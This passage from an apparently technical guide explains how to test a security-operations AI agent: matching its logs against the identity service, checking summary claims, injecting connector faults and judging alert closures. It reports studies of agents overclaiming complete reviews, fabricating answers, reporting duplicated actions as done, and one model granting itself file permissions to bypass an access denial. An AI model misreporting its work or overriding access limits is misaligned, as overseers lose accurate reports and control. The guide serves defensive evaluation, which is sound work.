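| Session revocations | Count |
|---|---|
| "Confirmed" in the agent's action log | 36 |
| In the identity service's log, under the agent's service account | 37 |
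| In both, with the same request number, account and approximate time | 36 |
| Only in the agent's log | 0 |
| Only in the identity service's log | 1 |

The unmatched action ended a finance manager's sessions at 14:22 on Thursday. There are at least three possible explanations. The agent may have made the request by a route its software doesn't log, the software may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. Zhao and colleagues work through a similar case, in which an agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails but the mail gateway shows four. They leave open who sent the fourth email until another record shows it.

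Suppose the identity service recorded the request as coming from the agent's server, and the server's login records show that no person was using it. Then the agent made the request, and its log is incomplete. No alert that week named the manager, so the agent also broke the rule against revoking sessions for an account outside the alert, which is enough to fail the pass mark for revocations.

The team has to match individual entries, because totals can agree by accident. If the agent's log had also contained one invented revocation, both totals would have been 37. An entry that appears only in the agent's log may be false, or it may record a request that the service accepted but never carried out. The second case needs its own test.

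For this comparison, the agent needs a service account that nobody else uses, and its log has to store the request numbers that the identity service returns. Someone outside the team that runs the agent should export the audit log. If the audit log is missing an hour of data, the comparison can't be used to check the agent's records for that hour.

Closures and searches are worth checking in the same way. The example agent closes about 1,780 alerts a week, and the ticket system keeps its own history of them. If that history shows that the agent closed an alert but there is no decision record, nobody can review the closure. Many SIEMs also log each account's searches, so the team can check whether the agent ran the mailbox search and which hours it covered.

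The first comparison will probably produce some harmless mismatches. Dai and colleagues' method flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records in one set when it used only the exceptions they had listed in advance. Most of these records ended with a tool result that the software never sent back to the model, so the result wasn't in the outside log of model traffic. After they added exceptions for such cases, the method flagged one record. A SOC can find its own harmless mismatches in a practice week and settle the rules before the week it uses for the evaluation. It should define exceptions by an entry's position or type, because if the rules ignore certain wording, a false entry could copy it.

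The outside log should also come from as close as possible to the system where the action takes effect. In another of Dai and colleagues' experiments, the agent's software changed a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the record received it, so the outside log of model traffic contained the same false result. A log of the programs running on the machine revealed the change in all 11 runs where it happened. In a SOC, a log of messages between the agent and its model therefore can't replace the identity service's log.

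### Reconstructing a decision from the record alone

Complete and accurate records may still be of little use to a reviewer. To find out, the team can give the decision records and action logs of 20 cases to an analyst who neither built the agent nor saw the runs. The analyst has no access to the original tickets, the live systems or the colleagues who handled the cases, and answers the same questions about each one. The team prepares the correct answers beforehand from saved test data and outside logs. It scores each response as correct, wrong or "cannot tell". Suppose half the cases ended in a revoked session and some of the results were:

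| Question | Correct | Cannot tell | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model and prompt versions made the decision? | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| What did each query search, and over what period? | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| Was any data missing? | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Who approved the revocation? (10 cases) | 0 | 10 | 0 |

All ten "cannot tell" answers about approval arose because the record has no approval field. Adding one would fix them all. Nian and colleagues prove more generally that if a rule depends on a field the record never contains, nobody can check compliance with the rule, however many other events are logged. The six wrong answers about missing data are more serious because the analyst had no reason to doubt them. The record probably presents incomplete searches as complete in those cases.

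The questions should also cover failed attempts. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, changes the text and then gets approval. A log of only the final email looks like routine work. Similarly, a reviewer of the clerk's case would want to know whether the agent had first tried to sign out the manager and been refused.

Nian and colleagues group the requirements for an audit under five headings: the record of actions, coverage of the stages around them (such as retries and approvals), compliance with policy, responsibility, and the trustworthiness of the evidence. They also propose a short "Auditability Card" for describing an agent system, which adds a question about what happens when logs are missing. The card would make a reasonable questionnaire for suppliers, but the evidence that most agents would do badly on it is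 indirect. It includes 617 security findings in six open-source projects, but these concern faults such as unchecked tool inputs and don't measure the quality of the logs.

A good reconstruction score shows that the records are usable, but not that they are true. In *Hearsay*, three language models that read agents' records identified the fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with at most 17% when they had only the final code. They were much worse at recovering what happened during a run, typically listing only 33% to 40% of the relevant steps. Readers also missed most of the tampering. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records and showed every version to three people. By majority vote, the readers suspected 37% of the altered records and 10% of the unaltered ones. The model that best distinguished the two suspected 49% of the altered records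 and 5% of the unaltered ones.

### Comparing the agent's summary with stored results

Analysts usually read the agent's summary first, and often read nothing else, but agents can badly overstate what they have done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 12 models to review every file in each of five collections, such as the code of a billing service. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except for one that refused three tasks, for a total of 1,140 runs. The researchers used the tool records to check which files the agent had opened. They counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it had reached the model.

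Even by that lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. Their final reports on these incomplete reviews fell into three groups:

- 52.8% explicitly claimed a complete review.
- 27.5% didn't mention the gap.
- 19.6% admitted it.

The first two groups make up the 80.4% that the researchers call misleading. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review failed to report 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. In a separate experiment with six of the models, requiring the agent to delegate work to other agents improved coverage, but most of the incomplete reviews were still misleading.

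These rates probably don't carry over to alert triage. The researchers made the collections large and complicated, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and a language model judged whether each report was misleading. A sign-in investigation may need only five queries, but an agent can make the same kind of false claim about one query as about a hundred files. *DeepFaith* (2026) cites some evidence from security work, in which Kramer and colleagues found that incident summaries written entirely by language models often left out key details and introduced factual errors.

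The team can measure this by splitting each summary into single factual claims and comparing every claim with a stored result. The labels below are adapted from *GSAR* (2026), a method for checking reports written by groups of agents. Suppose the agent's summary of the clerk's case made these six claims:

| Claim in the summary | Stored result | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The account had not used the Warsaw address in the previous 30 days | Query 1: complete, no earlier sign-in from that address | Supported |
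| Someone tried six other accounts from the same address | Query 3: complete, six failed sign-ins | Supported |
| The agent searched seven days of mailbox activity | Query 4: searched 09:40 to 09:54 only | Contradicted |
| There were no suspicious mailbox changes | Query 4: incomplete, newest record 09:39 | Unsupported |
| The new device does not belong to the clerk | Query 5: failed | Unsupported |
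| The clerk has no active sessions | Query at 10:01:30: none | Supported |

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) sets out which part of a run's record a checker should consult for each type of claim. The checker needs the logged call to verify that the agent called a tool, and the call's arguments to verify what it searched for. A claim that the agent did not do something, such as "the agent changed no other accounts", is harder to check. The checker has to search the whole log, and finding nothing proves little unless an outside log has shown that the agent's log is complete.

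Software can do part of this work. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) links an agent's claims to the actions, files and checks that support them, and demonstrates the system on data-analysis and coding examples. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) describes a design for security teams in which the software rejects findings that lack required fields, including references to evidence. But a summary can cite a real query that doesn't support the claim. Fixed rules can catch a "no changes" claim that cites an incomplete search, and a person should judge the claims that need interpretation. Using another language model as the judge is risky. The models in *Hearsay* overestimated by 18 to 55 percentage points how much of their own evidence had support beyond the agent's own words.

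The team should report both the share of claims that are false or unsupported and the share of summaries that contain at least one such claim. If 100 summaries contain 600 claims and 24 are false or unsupported, the error rate per claim is only 4%. But if those 24 claims are in 24 different summaries, an analyst will be misled about something in almost a quarter of cases.

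## Testing failed and faulty connectors

The tests so far have assumed that the agent's connectors work. In live use, a SIEM can time out, a service account's credential can expire or a log feed can fall behind, and the agent has to reach a verdict from whatever data it received. To test this, the team breaks one connector at a time and compares the results with runs in which every connector worked.

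In most published tests, agents handle a connector failure much better when the connector returns an error they can read than when it returns bad data without an error.

### Faults a SOC will meet

If the response in the last column doesn't work, the agent should escalate the alert and state what it could not check.

| Fault | What the agent receives | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| **Loud** | | |
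| Timeout on a search | An error after, say, 30 seconds | Retry once or twice |
| Expired credential | "Access denied" | Report it to the connector's owner; do not retry or try another account |
| Rate limit | A refusal, often with a waiting time | Wait that long, then repeat the search |
| Renamed field | "Unknown field" | Look up the current name and search again |
| **Quiet** | | |
| Truncated page | The first 100 rows of 340 | Fetch the other pages or narrow the search |
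| Delayed log ingestion | No rows for the last 15 minutes | Compare the newest record with the end of the search window; search again later |
| Stale reputation data | Last month's "harmless" rating for an address | Check the rating's date and give an old rating no weight |
| Ignored filter | Rows for every address instead of one | Check that the rows match the filter |
| Wrong time zone | Rows from the wrong hour | Check that the sign-in behind the alert appears at the expected time |
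| **Actions** | | |
| The service accepts a request but does not carry it out | "Accepted" | Query the account until the change appears |
| The service carries out a request but its reply gets lost | A timeout | Check the account before repeating the request |
| The service completes half of a two-step response | Sessions revoked, password unchanged | Check both steps and repeat only the missing one |

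Whether a fault produces an error depends partly on the service. If an update renames the field "src_ip", one SIEM will reject a search that uses the old name, while another will drop the filter and return sign-ins from every address. An agent that mistakes those results for sign-ins from Warsaw may conclude that the clerk often works there.

*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found this behaviour in commercial data services. One people-search service expected a range of company sizes in the form "51,200" and returned 28,417 people. For "51-200" it returned 160,884, the same number as with no size filter. A search for "vice_president" instead of "vp" returned nobody. All these responses carried a success code. A log store that expects "PL" could treat a search for "Poland" the same way.

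The researchers sent deliberately faulty requests to 27 vendors. When a machine-readable rule defined the accepted values, all 111 faulty requests produced an error. When only a written description gave the rule, 44 of 61 failed without an error. Several of the researchers work for Monid, whose software relayed every request and rejects those that break a machine-readable rule. The 111 errors may therefore reflect Monid's checks as much as the vendors' own.

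Quiet failures are also common in public research databases. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) found at least one kind in 11 of the 15 databases it examined. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count, which was up to 691 times too large. When a request exceeded the page limit, six of 14 returned fewer records than requested without reporting an error. Three dropped a filter whose value contained a typo.

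Neither study covered a SIEM or an identity service. A SOC can check its own by running the same search with the correct filter, with a misspelt filter name and with no filter. If the misspelt version returns as many rows as the unfiltered one, and the correct version returns fewer, the service ignores filters it doesn't recognise.

### Injecting one fault at a time

Fault injection means causing a chosen failure on purpose during a test. For a SOC agent, it takes five steps:

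1. **Record a clean run.** Run the agent on a frozen test case and store every tool call with its response.
2. **Place a proxy between the agent and the connector.** A proxy is a program that receives each tool call and either passes it on or answers it. The agent and the connector need no changes.
3. **Inject one fault at a chosen call.** In the clerk's case, the proxy might cut the response to the first search for sign-ins from the Warsaw address, and answer every other call normally.
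4. **Confirm that the fault fired.** The proxy's log should show that the agent made the chosen call and that the altered response differed from the original.
5. **Compare the result with the clean run.** Find the first step at which the two runs differ, then compare their verdicts and actions.

*AgentCheck*, a free testing tool, follows this pattern (Mazumder and Lia, 2026). It answers repeated calls from the stored responses and changes exactly one of them. If the agent makes a call that has no stored response, the call goes to the live tool. A SOC should send such calls to the frozen copy of its logs instead, or the run will mix old data with current data. AgentCheck can also apply a remedy and inject the same fault again to test whether the remedy fixes that failure.

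Step 4 is easy to skip, but skipping it makes an agent look better than it is. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, planned 2,100 runs with a fault. In 118 of them, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. In another 84, the fault should have truncated a result but changed nothing, for example because the result had only one row.

A single clean run is also a poor standard for step 5. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) compared pairs of fault-free runs of the same model on the same task, and only 63.3% of the pairs ended in the same state. If an agent that hits a timeout ends in the same state as its clean run 60% of the time, the timeout probably had little effect. The team should therefore repeat both the clean run and the faulted run, say five times each.

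To test action faults, the team needs a copy of the identity service that changes its accounts when it receives a request. If the proxy only simulates revoking sessions, the agent can't check the result, and the team can't count what the agent changed.

### Scoring the result

A single success rate doesn't distinguish an agent that escalates because it lacks data from one that confidently closes a case that is a real attack, so the team should count four outcomes separately. In the table, the proxy has removed the clerk's new forwarding rule from the mailbox search results.

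| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Correct recovery | The agent sees that the mailbox log stops at 09:39, searches again later, finds the rule and escalates |
| Open admission of the gap | The agent escalates and states that it could not check the mailbox after 09:39 |
| Silent wrong verdict | The agent writes that the mailbox shows no changes and closes the alert |
| Harmful action | The agent revokes the sessions of an account outside the alert |

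Any run that contains a harmful action belongs in the last row, whatever the verdict was. An admission should count only if the agent also escalates. In one of Dip and colleagues' tests, software warned agents that a result had failed a check, and 40% of the wrong answers that followed mentioned the warning.

The fault also has to hide evidence that decides the verdict. An agent that misses the fault on a harmless alert will still reach the right verdict, so the team should inject quiet faults mainly into attack cases and remove the decisive record.

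These outcomes should be judged by facts that a program or a reviewer can check: the verdict, the gap stated in the decision record and the changes in the identity service's log. Kaynar and colleagues first had two language models sort 216 runs into behavioural types such as "retry loop" and "drift", and the models agreed on only 67% of them. The same models agreed on 94% when they compared final answers with the known truth.

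Some behaviour that researchers count as recovery would be harmful in a SOC. When Kaynar and colleagues let agents change file permissions, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers on "permission denied" faults rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, because it gave itself access to the files. A SOC agent that did this after its credential expired would be bypassing its access limits.

The team can estimate how much faults add to the miss rate. Let f be the share of attack alerts on which a fault hides decisive data, m₀ the miss rate with working connectors and m₁ the miss rate under the fault. The overall miss rate is

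m = (1 − f) × m₀ + f × m₁

Suppose the agent misses 2% of attacks normally and 40% under faults, and faults affect 5% of attack alerts (f = 0.05). The overall miss rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.9%, so the agent meets the example's 3% limit in a clean test but not in use. The connectors' error logs help estimate f for loud faults. For quiet faults, the team has to compare past search results with what the logs eventually contained.

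Running ten attack cases five times each under each of the twelve faults gives 600 faulted runs. A test of this size can expose serious weaknesses but can't show that failures are rare.

### A search that returns 100 of 340 sign-ins

Suppose a detection rule flags password spraying from one address. The agent asks the SIEM for every overnight sign-in attempt from that address. The log holds 340, and only number 240 succeeded. The connector returns the first 100 rows with a success code. All 100 are failures, so the agent writes that every attempt failed and closes the alert as harmless. The intruder still has a working password for one account, and no one is investigating.

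If the successful attempt were equally likely to be anywhere in the list, the first page would contain it 29% of the time (100/340). Repeating the search would return the same 100 rows. A good agent would fetch the remaining three pages or search only for successful attempts, which would return a single row.

The team should test truncated responses in two versions. In the first, the response includes the line "total: 340", so an agent that closes the alert has ignored visible evidence that rows are missing, and clearer instructions may help. In the second, the response gives no total, and the only clue is that the number of rows equals the page limit. In that case, engineers should change the connector so that it reports when rows are missing.

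Kaynar and colleagues tested a similar fault, truncated results. In one run, an agent added up half the rows of a sales table and reported revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. Truncation led to a confident wrong answer in 38.3% of runs, more than any other fault in the study. Those runs include about 100 in which the fault never occurred or changed nothing. If none of those 100 produced a confident wrong answer, the rate in the others was about 56%.

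In 91% of runs where a fault truncated or garbled the data, the agents repeated the call at most once. They gave false answers far less often when the call was explicitly refused (16.0%) than when it returned misleading partial data at the same point in the task (35.2%).

### A session revocation that times out after succeeding

In the clerk's case, at 09:58:12, the agent asks the identity service to revoke all sessions. Suppose the service ends them a second later but its reply gets lost. At 09:58:42 the agent receives a timeout. It would receive the same message if the request had never arrived or were still waiting in a queue.

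Each simple reaction can do harm. If the agent reports that the revocation failed, an analyst may disable the whole account. If it assumes success but the request never arrived, the intruder stays signed in. If it repeats the request at 10:05, it may end the session the clerk has just opened with a new password. Repeating a password reset would be worse, because it could cancel the password the help desk has just given the clerk.

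A safe retry works like this:

1. Before sending the request, the agent's software creates a unique request identifier and stores it with the intended action.
2. After a timeout, it marks the result as unknown and asks the identity service for the account's active sessions and their start times.
3. If no session from before 09:58:12 remains, it records the revocation as confirmed and does not repeat it. A newer session may be the clerk's.
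4. If an older session remains, it sends the request again with the same identifier.
5. If it still can't tell after a fixed number of attempts, it escalates.

Engineers call such an identifier an idempotency key. A service that supports these keys carries out the request for each key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result. The number that a service returns in its reply can't be used for this, because that reply was lost.

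Without a key, checking the account before resending a request is unsafe if the original may still be in a queue. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves this by comparing two situations. In the first, the original request is lost, so an agent that finishes the job must eventually resend it. In the second, the original is delayed and runs after the agent would have resent it. Every check before then gives the same result in both situations, so the agent also resends in the second, and the action happens twice. If the service guarantees that a request runs within a time Δ or not at all, and changes take up to λ to become visible, the agent can safely wait Δ + λ and then check. Few services publish such a limit.

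Li tested nine models in 25,930 runs on simulated services for billing, email, tickets and similar work. When an action had succeeded but its reply was lost, the six stronger models repeated it in only 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. When the original request was still in a queue, they duplicated it in 56% of runs. When the network itself delivered a request twice, the action happened twice in 74% of runs, and only a key sent with the first attempt could have prevented this. The task instructions required each action to happen exactly once. Without that requirement, the weaker and faster models duplicated actions much more often.

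Keys helped much more than waiting. When delays were long and unpredictable, even waiting an hour before checking gave the right result in only 84% of runs. When every action accepted a key, the models used keys in 98% of runs with a fault, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Most of the remaining duplicates came from runs where the first attempt had no key. In two runs, the model made up a new key for the retry, and both produced a duplicate. The software around the model should therefore create the key and reuse it for retries.

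Agents also misreported what they had done. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so a SOC testing this fault has to count revocations in the identity service's log. It should run each case with the same timeout message in three versions, where the request never runs, runs immediately or runs 90 seconds later.

Responses with two steps need a check that covers both. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, define success as a list of conditions that must all hold. If the response to the clerk's alert is to revoke the sessions and reset the password, the condition is

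success = (no session from before 09:58:12) AND (password changed after 09:58:12)

A check that covers only sessions would pass a half-completed response, so the intruder could sign in again with the old password. Mansoor and colleagues also let a check return "unknown", which an agent needs when a change may take a minute to appear. They report that checking before each retry greatly reduced duplicate actions. But they told the agents in the comparison group to retry without checking, so the study doesn't show how much the method would improve an agent that already checks.

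### What published tests found

None of the main studies tested a security operations agent. They used office tasks, file and database work, and general questions.

Kraishan made the most direct comparison of loud and quiet failures. Six models attempted 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel and managing files, in 1,920 trials. Excluding trials in which the planned fault never occurred left 1,694, of which 384 were fault-free. Three faults were loud: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. The quiet fault altered a returned value, for example by changing a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of loud trials and 58.8% of quiet ones. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had worked, so some of the apparent detections were probably false alarms. A language model judged whether the agent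 had noticed a problem, and it agreed with a human on 86% of a sample.

Reasoning models detected faults at a rate 9.3 percentage points lower than their ordinary counterparts and changed their next step more often, but recovered no better. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped models from writing out their reasoning, confident wrong answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. The results are compatible despite appearing to conflict, because the first study compared different models and the second compared the same models with and without written reasoning. A SOC can't assume from either result that a reasoning model will be safer.

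Kaynar and colleagues ran four models on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and injected nine types of fault. Across the 2,100 faulted runs, the models' correct recovery rates ranged from 19% to 68%, and their confident fabrication rates from 6% to 26%. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 (63% against 68%) but fabricated more than three times as often, so a SOC that compared only their success rates would miss the more important difference. When a fault denied access, the models usually reported the failure honestly.

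Mazumder and Lia tested five agents on 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 fault types. The best agent, built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, passed 105 and the weakest passed 77. Together, the five passed 92% of the scenarios with failed calls or changed fields, but only 47.5% of those with stale, contradictory, irrelevant or missing data. In one scenario, the tool returned the 2011 census figure, clearly labelled with its year, in response to a question about India's current population. Three of the five agents reported that figure as current. An agent could likewise treat an old reputation rating as current.

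In Dip and colleagues' main experiment, agents counted the records in a catalogue that matched two or three conditions. In faulted runs, the catalogue silently ignored a filter, capped the total or made a similar error. Seven open-weight models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of these runs. Three newer commercial models did little better, at 70.2%, and the worst of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was wrong in 89.4%. The catalogue returned only a number, so agents could not check the count against the records. SOC agents can usually see the underlying records, which should make an ignored filter easier to spot.

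*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) reports much better results. Two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, did scheduling, travel, support and shopping tasks in 1,280 episodes. In tests of one fault type at a time, agents succeeded in 98.75% of episodes with timeouts, 97.5% with partial responses and 93.75% with rate limits. Each type had 80 episodes, so the best and worst of these results differ by only four episodes. The study's best-known result, a fall in success from 96.9% to 88.1%, came from rewording the tasks rather than from faults.

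### Why the studies disagree

The studies that find agents robust usually inject milder faults. Gupta's software made about 17.5% of tool calls fail at random. A scheduling task took about two calls, so roughly two-thirds of such tasks would have had no fault. Timeouts also cleared on a retry. Rabanser and colleagues' fault test was mild too. Kaynar and colleagues, by contrast, aimed each fault at a call the task needed, and six of their nine fault types never cleared.

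The effect of truncation also depends on the scoring. Gupta checked the final state of the system, such as whether a flight booking existed, so a truncated list of flights does no harm if the right flight is still on it. Kaynar and colleagues checked the answer itself, which was often a total that needed every row.

In Kraishan's trials, how harmful altered values appear depends on the measure. Agents given altered values reached the same final state as a clean run in 60.4% of trials, close to the 63.3% agreement between two clean runs, so the fault was almost harmless by that measure. But agents failed to notice the fault in 41% of the same trials. Comparing final states can miss this failure because a wrong value that an agent only reads affects its report but not the system.

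Alert triage resembles the tests in which agents did worse, because the verdict depends on what the agent read, the decisive evidence may be a single row, and a faulty connector may stay faulty all day. A SOC should give little weight to a supplier's claim of robustness unless the supplier tested the agent with persistent faults that raise no error, and scored its verdicts.

### What each remedy leaves untouched

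Retries fix faults that clear by themselves. On the weakest agent in Mazumder and Lia's study, automatic retries raised success on timeouts from 3 in 10 scenarios to all of them, but success on stale data stayed at 3 or 4 in 10 with every remedy tried. In Dip and colleagues' catalogue, where the fault repeated on every call, sending each call twice left 74.4% of answers wrong. Retrying actions is also dangerous. In Li's tests, automatically repeating failed calls cut the share of runs with exactly the right actions from 72% to 50%. A SOC should allow automatic retries only for searches and for actions that carry a key to prevent duplicates.

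Instructions in the prompt do little about quiet failures. Kraishan told two models to check after every call whether the result was what they expected, and detection did not improve. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never invent values. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but agents can't report a gap they haven't noticed, and with truncated data fabrication went from 38% to 40%.

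In Dip and colleagues' tests, a specific warning that identified the suspect result reduced wrong answers on the open-weight models only from 74.0% to 70.1%. Adding permission to answer that the count "cannot be determined" lowered the rate to 18.2%, although it ranged from 0% to 59% between models. A SOC agent's instructions should likewise permit it to escalate whenever it can't complete a check.

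Kaynar and colleagues also had software check whether the values in an agent's answer appeared in its tool results or followed from them, with a stronger model supervising. This cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. For truncated data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In the password-spraying example, the agent's summary would pass such a check because it matched all 100 rows the agent received.

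An invariant check tests a relationship that must hold if the service works. Let N be the number of rows a search returns. For any condition C,

N(matching C) + N(not matching C) = N(all)

Suppose the clerk's account has 64 sign-ins, one of them from Warsaw. Searches for "Warsaw" and "not Warsaw" should return 1 and 63, which add up to 64. If the SIEM ignores the filter, both return 64, and the sum is 128. The check also catches the truncated search. With a cap of 100 rows, the SIEM reports 1 successful attempt, 100 failed attempts and 100 attempts in total, but the successful and failed attempts add up to 101.

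Dip and colleagues had the software run this check and withhold any count that failed it twice, so the agent could not report it. Wrong answers fell from 74.0% to 1.7% on the open-weight models and from 70.2% to 0.5% on the commercial ones. Most of the wrong answers became "cannot be determined", but correct answers under faults also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%. On six fault types that the researchers wrote after finishing the method, the software alone still released wrong counts in 24.5% of cases. Another version repaired failed counts automatically and returned 49 wrong numbers marked as verified. A SOC should block a closure when the check fails and leave the repair to an engineer.

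The count check can't detect data that is consistently wrong. The sums still agree if the mailbox logs are late and all three searches return zero, or if every search covers the wrong hour. To catch these faults, the SOC can write a harmless marker event to each log source every few minutes and have the connector look for it. A missing marker means the logs are late, and a marker with the wrong time means the search or the source uses the wrong time zone. Reputation data needs a maximum age, after which the connector stops returning the rating.

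Connectors can also make some otherwise unnoticed failures produce errors by rejecting field names and values that aren't on a fixed list. Before Li and colleagues added the accepted terms to one service's machine-readable description, models used a wrong term in all 88 attempts. Afterward, they did so in none of 89. Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation with a misnamed filter for nine real databases. Rejecting undocumented parameters reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.0%, but had no effect when the documentation gave a valid parameter with the wrong date format.

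| Remedy | Helps with | Leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic retries | Timeouts, rate limits | Expired credentials, lasting quiet faults; can duplicate actions |
| General instructions to check results or admit gaps | Some explicit errors | Most quiet faults |
| Comparing the answer with tool results | Invented values | Truncated or stale data |
| Count check that blocks closure | Ignored filters, capped results | Late logs, wrong time zones, stale ratings |
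| Marker events and age limits | Late logs, wrong time zones, stale ratings | Ignored filters, truncated pages |
| Fixed lists of fields and values | Renamed fields, misspelt filters | Valid requests that return bad data |
| Request keys and a check of every step | Lost replies, half-completed responses | Wrong decisions about whether to act |

Blocking closures can overload analysts when a fault lasts. The example agent handles about 286 alerts a day and normally escalates about 31. If the SIEM breaks for a day and the agent escalates everything, analysts receive about 286 alerts, or about 214 hours of work at 45 minutes each. The team should decide beforehand how many blocked closures in an hour will pause the agent. Analysts can then take the most urgent alerts, and the agent can rerun the rest once the connector works. The fault tests should include such an outage, because an agent that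 handles one failed search correctly may still overload the team when 200 fail.

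## Testing whether closed alerts rest on evidence

Even when every connector works, an agent can close an alert about a real attack because it searched too narrowly or skipped a necessary search. It can make either mistake and still be right to close a harmless alert, so the team has to check what each closure was based on.

### When an empty result supports closing

An empty search result is evidence only about what the agent searched for. If the agent searches complete logs for changes to the clerk's mailbox between 09:40 and 10:10 and finds none, then nobody changed the mailbox in that half hour. How much this counts against an attack depends on how likely an intruder would have been to change it then.

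Let s be the share of attacks in which a search returns some sign of the attack. An agent that closes alerts whenever that search is empty has a miss rate of

1 − s

If 40% of intruders alter the mailbox within half an hour, closing alerts just because a mailbox search found nothing would miss 60% of attacks. To meet the example's 3% threshold for closing alerts without review, the search would have to reveal 97% of attacks, which few single searches could do.

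Several empty searches are better evidence than one. If three searches reveal 40%, 70% and 80% of attacks, and they fail independently, all three will be empty in 3.6% of attacks (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2). But searches seldom fail independently. An agent that misreads the time zone will search the wrong hour all three times, and a careful intruder leaves few traces for any of them to find.

A record that explains the alert is stronger evidence than any number of searches that find nothing. Suppose one record shows that the Warsaw address belongs to the company's VPN, and another, from the endpoint tool, shows that the IT department issued the new device to the clerk that morning. Together, these records explain everything that set off the alert.

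A search can also return results and still be too narrow. In one test by Tsegai and colleagues, an attacker had requested a long series of guessed page addresses from a website. The agent searched for the one page named in the alert, got back only the alert it already had, and closed it. A search for the attacker's network address would probably have shown the whole series.

### How often agents close alerts after finding nothing

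In ALERT-BENCH, the agent starts with only the alert and has to decide what to search for, whereas SIABench gives it the traffic file that contains the evidence. Tsegai and colleagues built ALERT-BENCH by replaying four days of recorded logs through Wazuh, a free SIEM. They tested 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which came from the attack in those logs. They ran each of five common approaches once per alert, all with GPT-4.1.

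| Approach | How it works | Attack alerts missed, of 225 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three tool calls, then decides | 91 (40.4%) |
| ReAct | Chooses each search after reading the last result | 116 (51.6%) |
| Self-Consistency | Takes the majority verdict of three ReAct runs | 122 (54.2%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 115 (51.1%) |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then asks and answers checking questions | 158 (70.2%) |

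The counts for ReAct and Self-Refine follow from other published totals.

ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts (69 of 70) when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% (47 of 155) when at least one did. After finding nothing, Direct-Prompt closed 80% of attack alerts, and the other four approaches each closed at least 88%. Further searching often led to fewer escalations. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attacks when no search came back empty, but 11.9% after two empty results.

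These figures don't prove that the empty results caused the closures, because some attacks may be both hard to find in the logs and hard to recognise. Harmless alerts served as a control, and finding records changed their closure rate by at most 2.8 percentage points. This control is weak because the agents closed nearly all harmless alerts anyway. A better test would be to remove records from a case and run the agent on it again.

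An agent that closes alerts after finding nothing can be right most of the time and still miss a substantial share of attacks. Across the five approaches, closing alerts this way produced 937 correct closures and 211 missed attacks, so it was right 82% of the time. At the same rates, the example agent would make about 363 correct closures a week and miss about four attacks, almost a fifth of the total. 99% of these closures would be correct.

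The agents also did not investigate more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating one, even though nobody else will check a closed alert. ReAct averaged 0.92 searches that returned records before a closure and 1.24 before an escalation.

Models newer than GPT-4.1 (April 2025) make similar mistakes. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested Gemini 4 on alerts from a simulated company whose systems resemble Google's. When given each alert and up to 25 related events, the model closed 21 of 59 alerts caused by attacks. A version that could investigate with tools closed 18 of 46. Some of these attacks still had other open alerts, but 12 of the 39 detected attacks in the first test and 9 of 39 in the second had none. Neither version cited an event absent from the evidence, so a check for invented citations would have caught none of these closures.

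### Self-review and majority voting

Asking an agent to check its own work made the results worse in ALERT-BENCH. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 mistakes and turning 79 correct verdicts into wrong ones. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 mistakes but made 132 correct verdicts wrong.

The two reviews did different kinds of harm. Self-Refine mostly turned closures into escalations, which raised needless escalations from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification turned 79 escalations into closures, and the number of attacks caught fell from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the agent had no new record and was reinterpreting the same evidence with its earlier reasoning still in view.

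Majority voting did not help either. Self-Consistency, which takes the majority answer from three runs, missed 122 attacks, compared with 116 for ReAct, a difference small enough to be chance. The three runs used the same method, so they tended to miss the same attacks. Self-Consistency also used more than five times as many tokens per alert as Direct-Prompt, which missed fewer attacks.

Different approaches made more varied mistakes. For 199 of the 225 attacks, at least one of the five approaches escalated the alert. A SOC that escalated an alert whenever any of them did would have missed 11.6% of attacks and escalated 14% of harmless alerts. That miss rate exceeds even the example's 10% limit for an agent that only recommends verdicts.

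### AIDA's stricter procedure for closing alerts

Tsegai and colleagues designed their own agent, AIDA, to address these failures. It divides the work between ordinary software and three roles that a language model plays:

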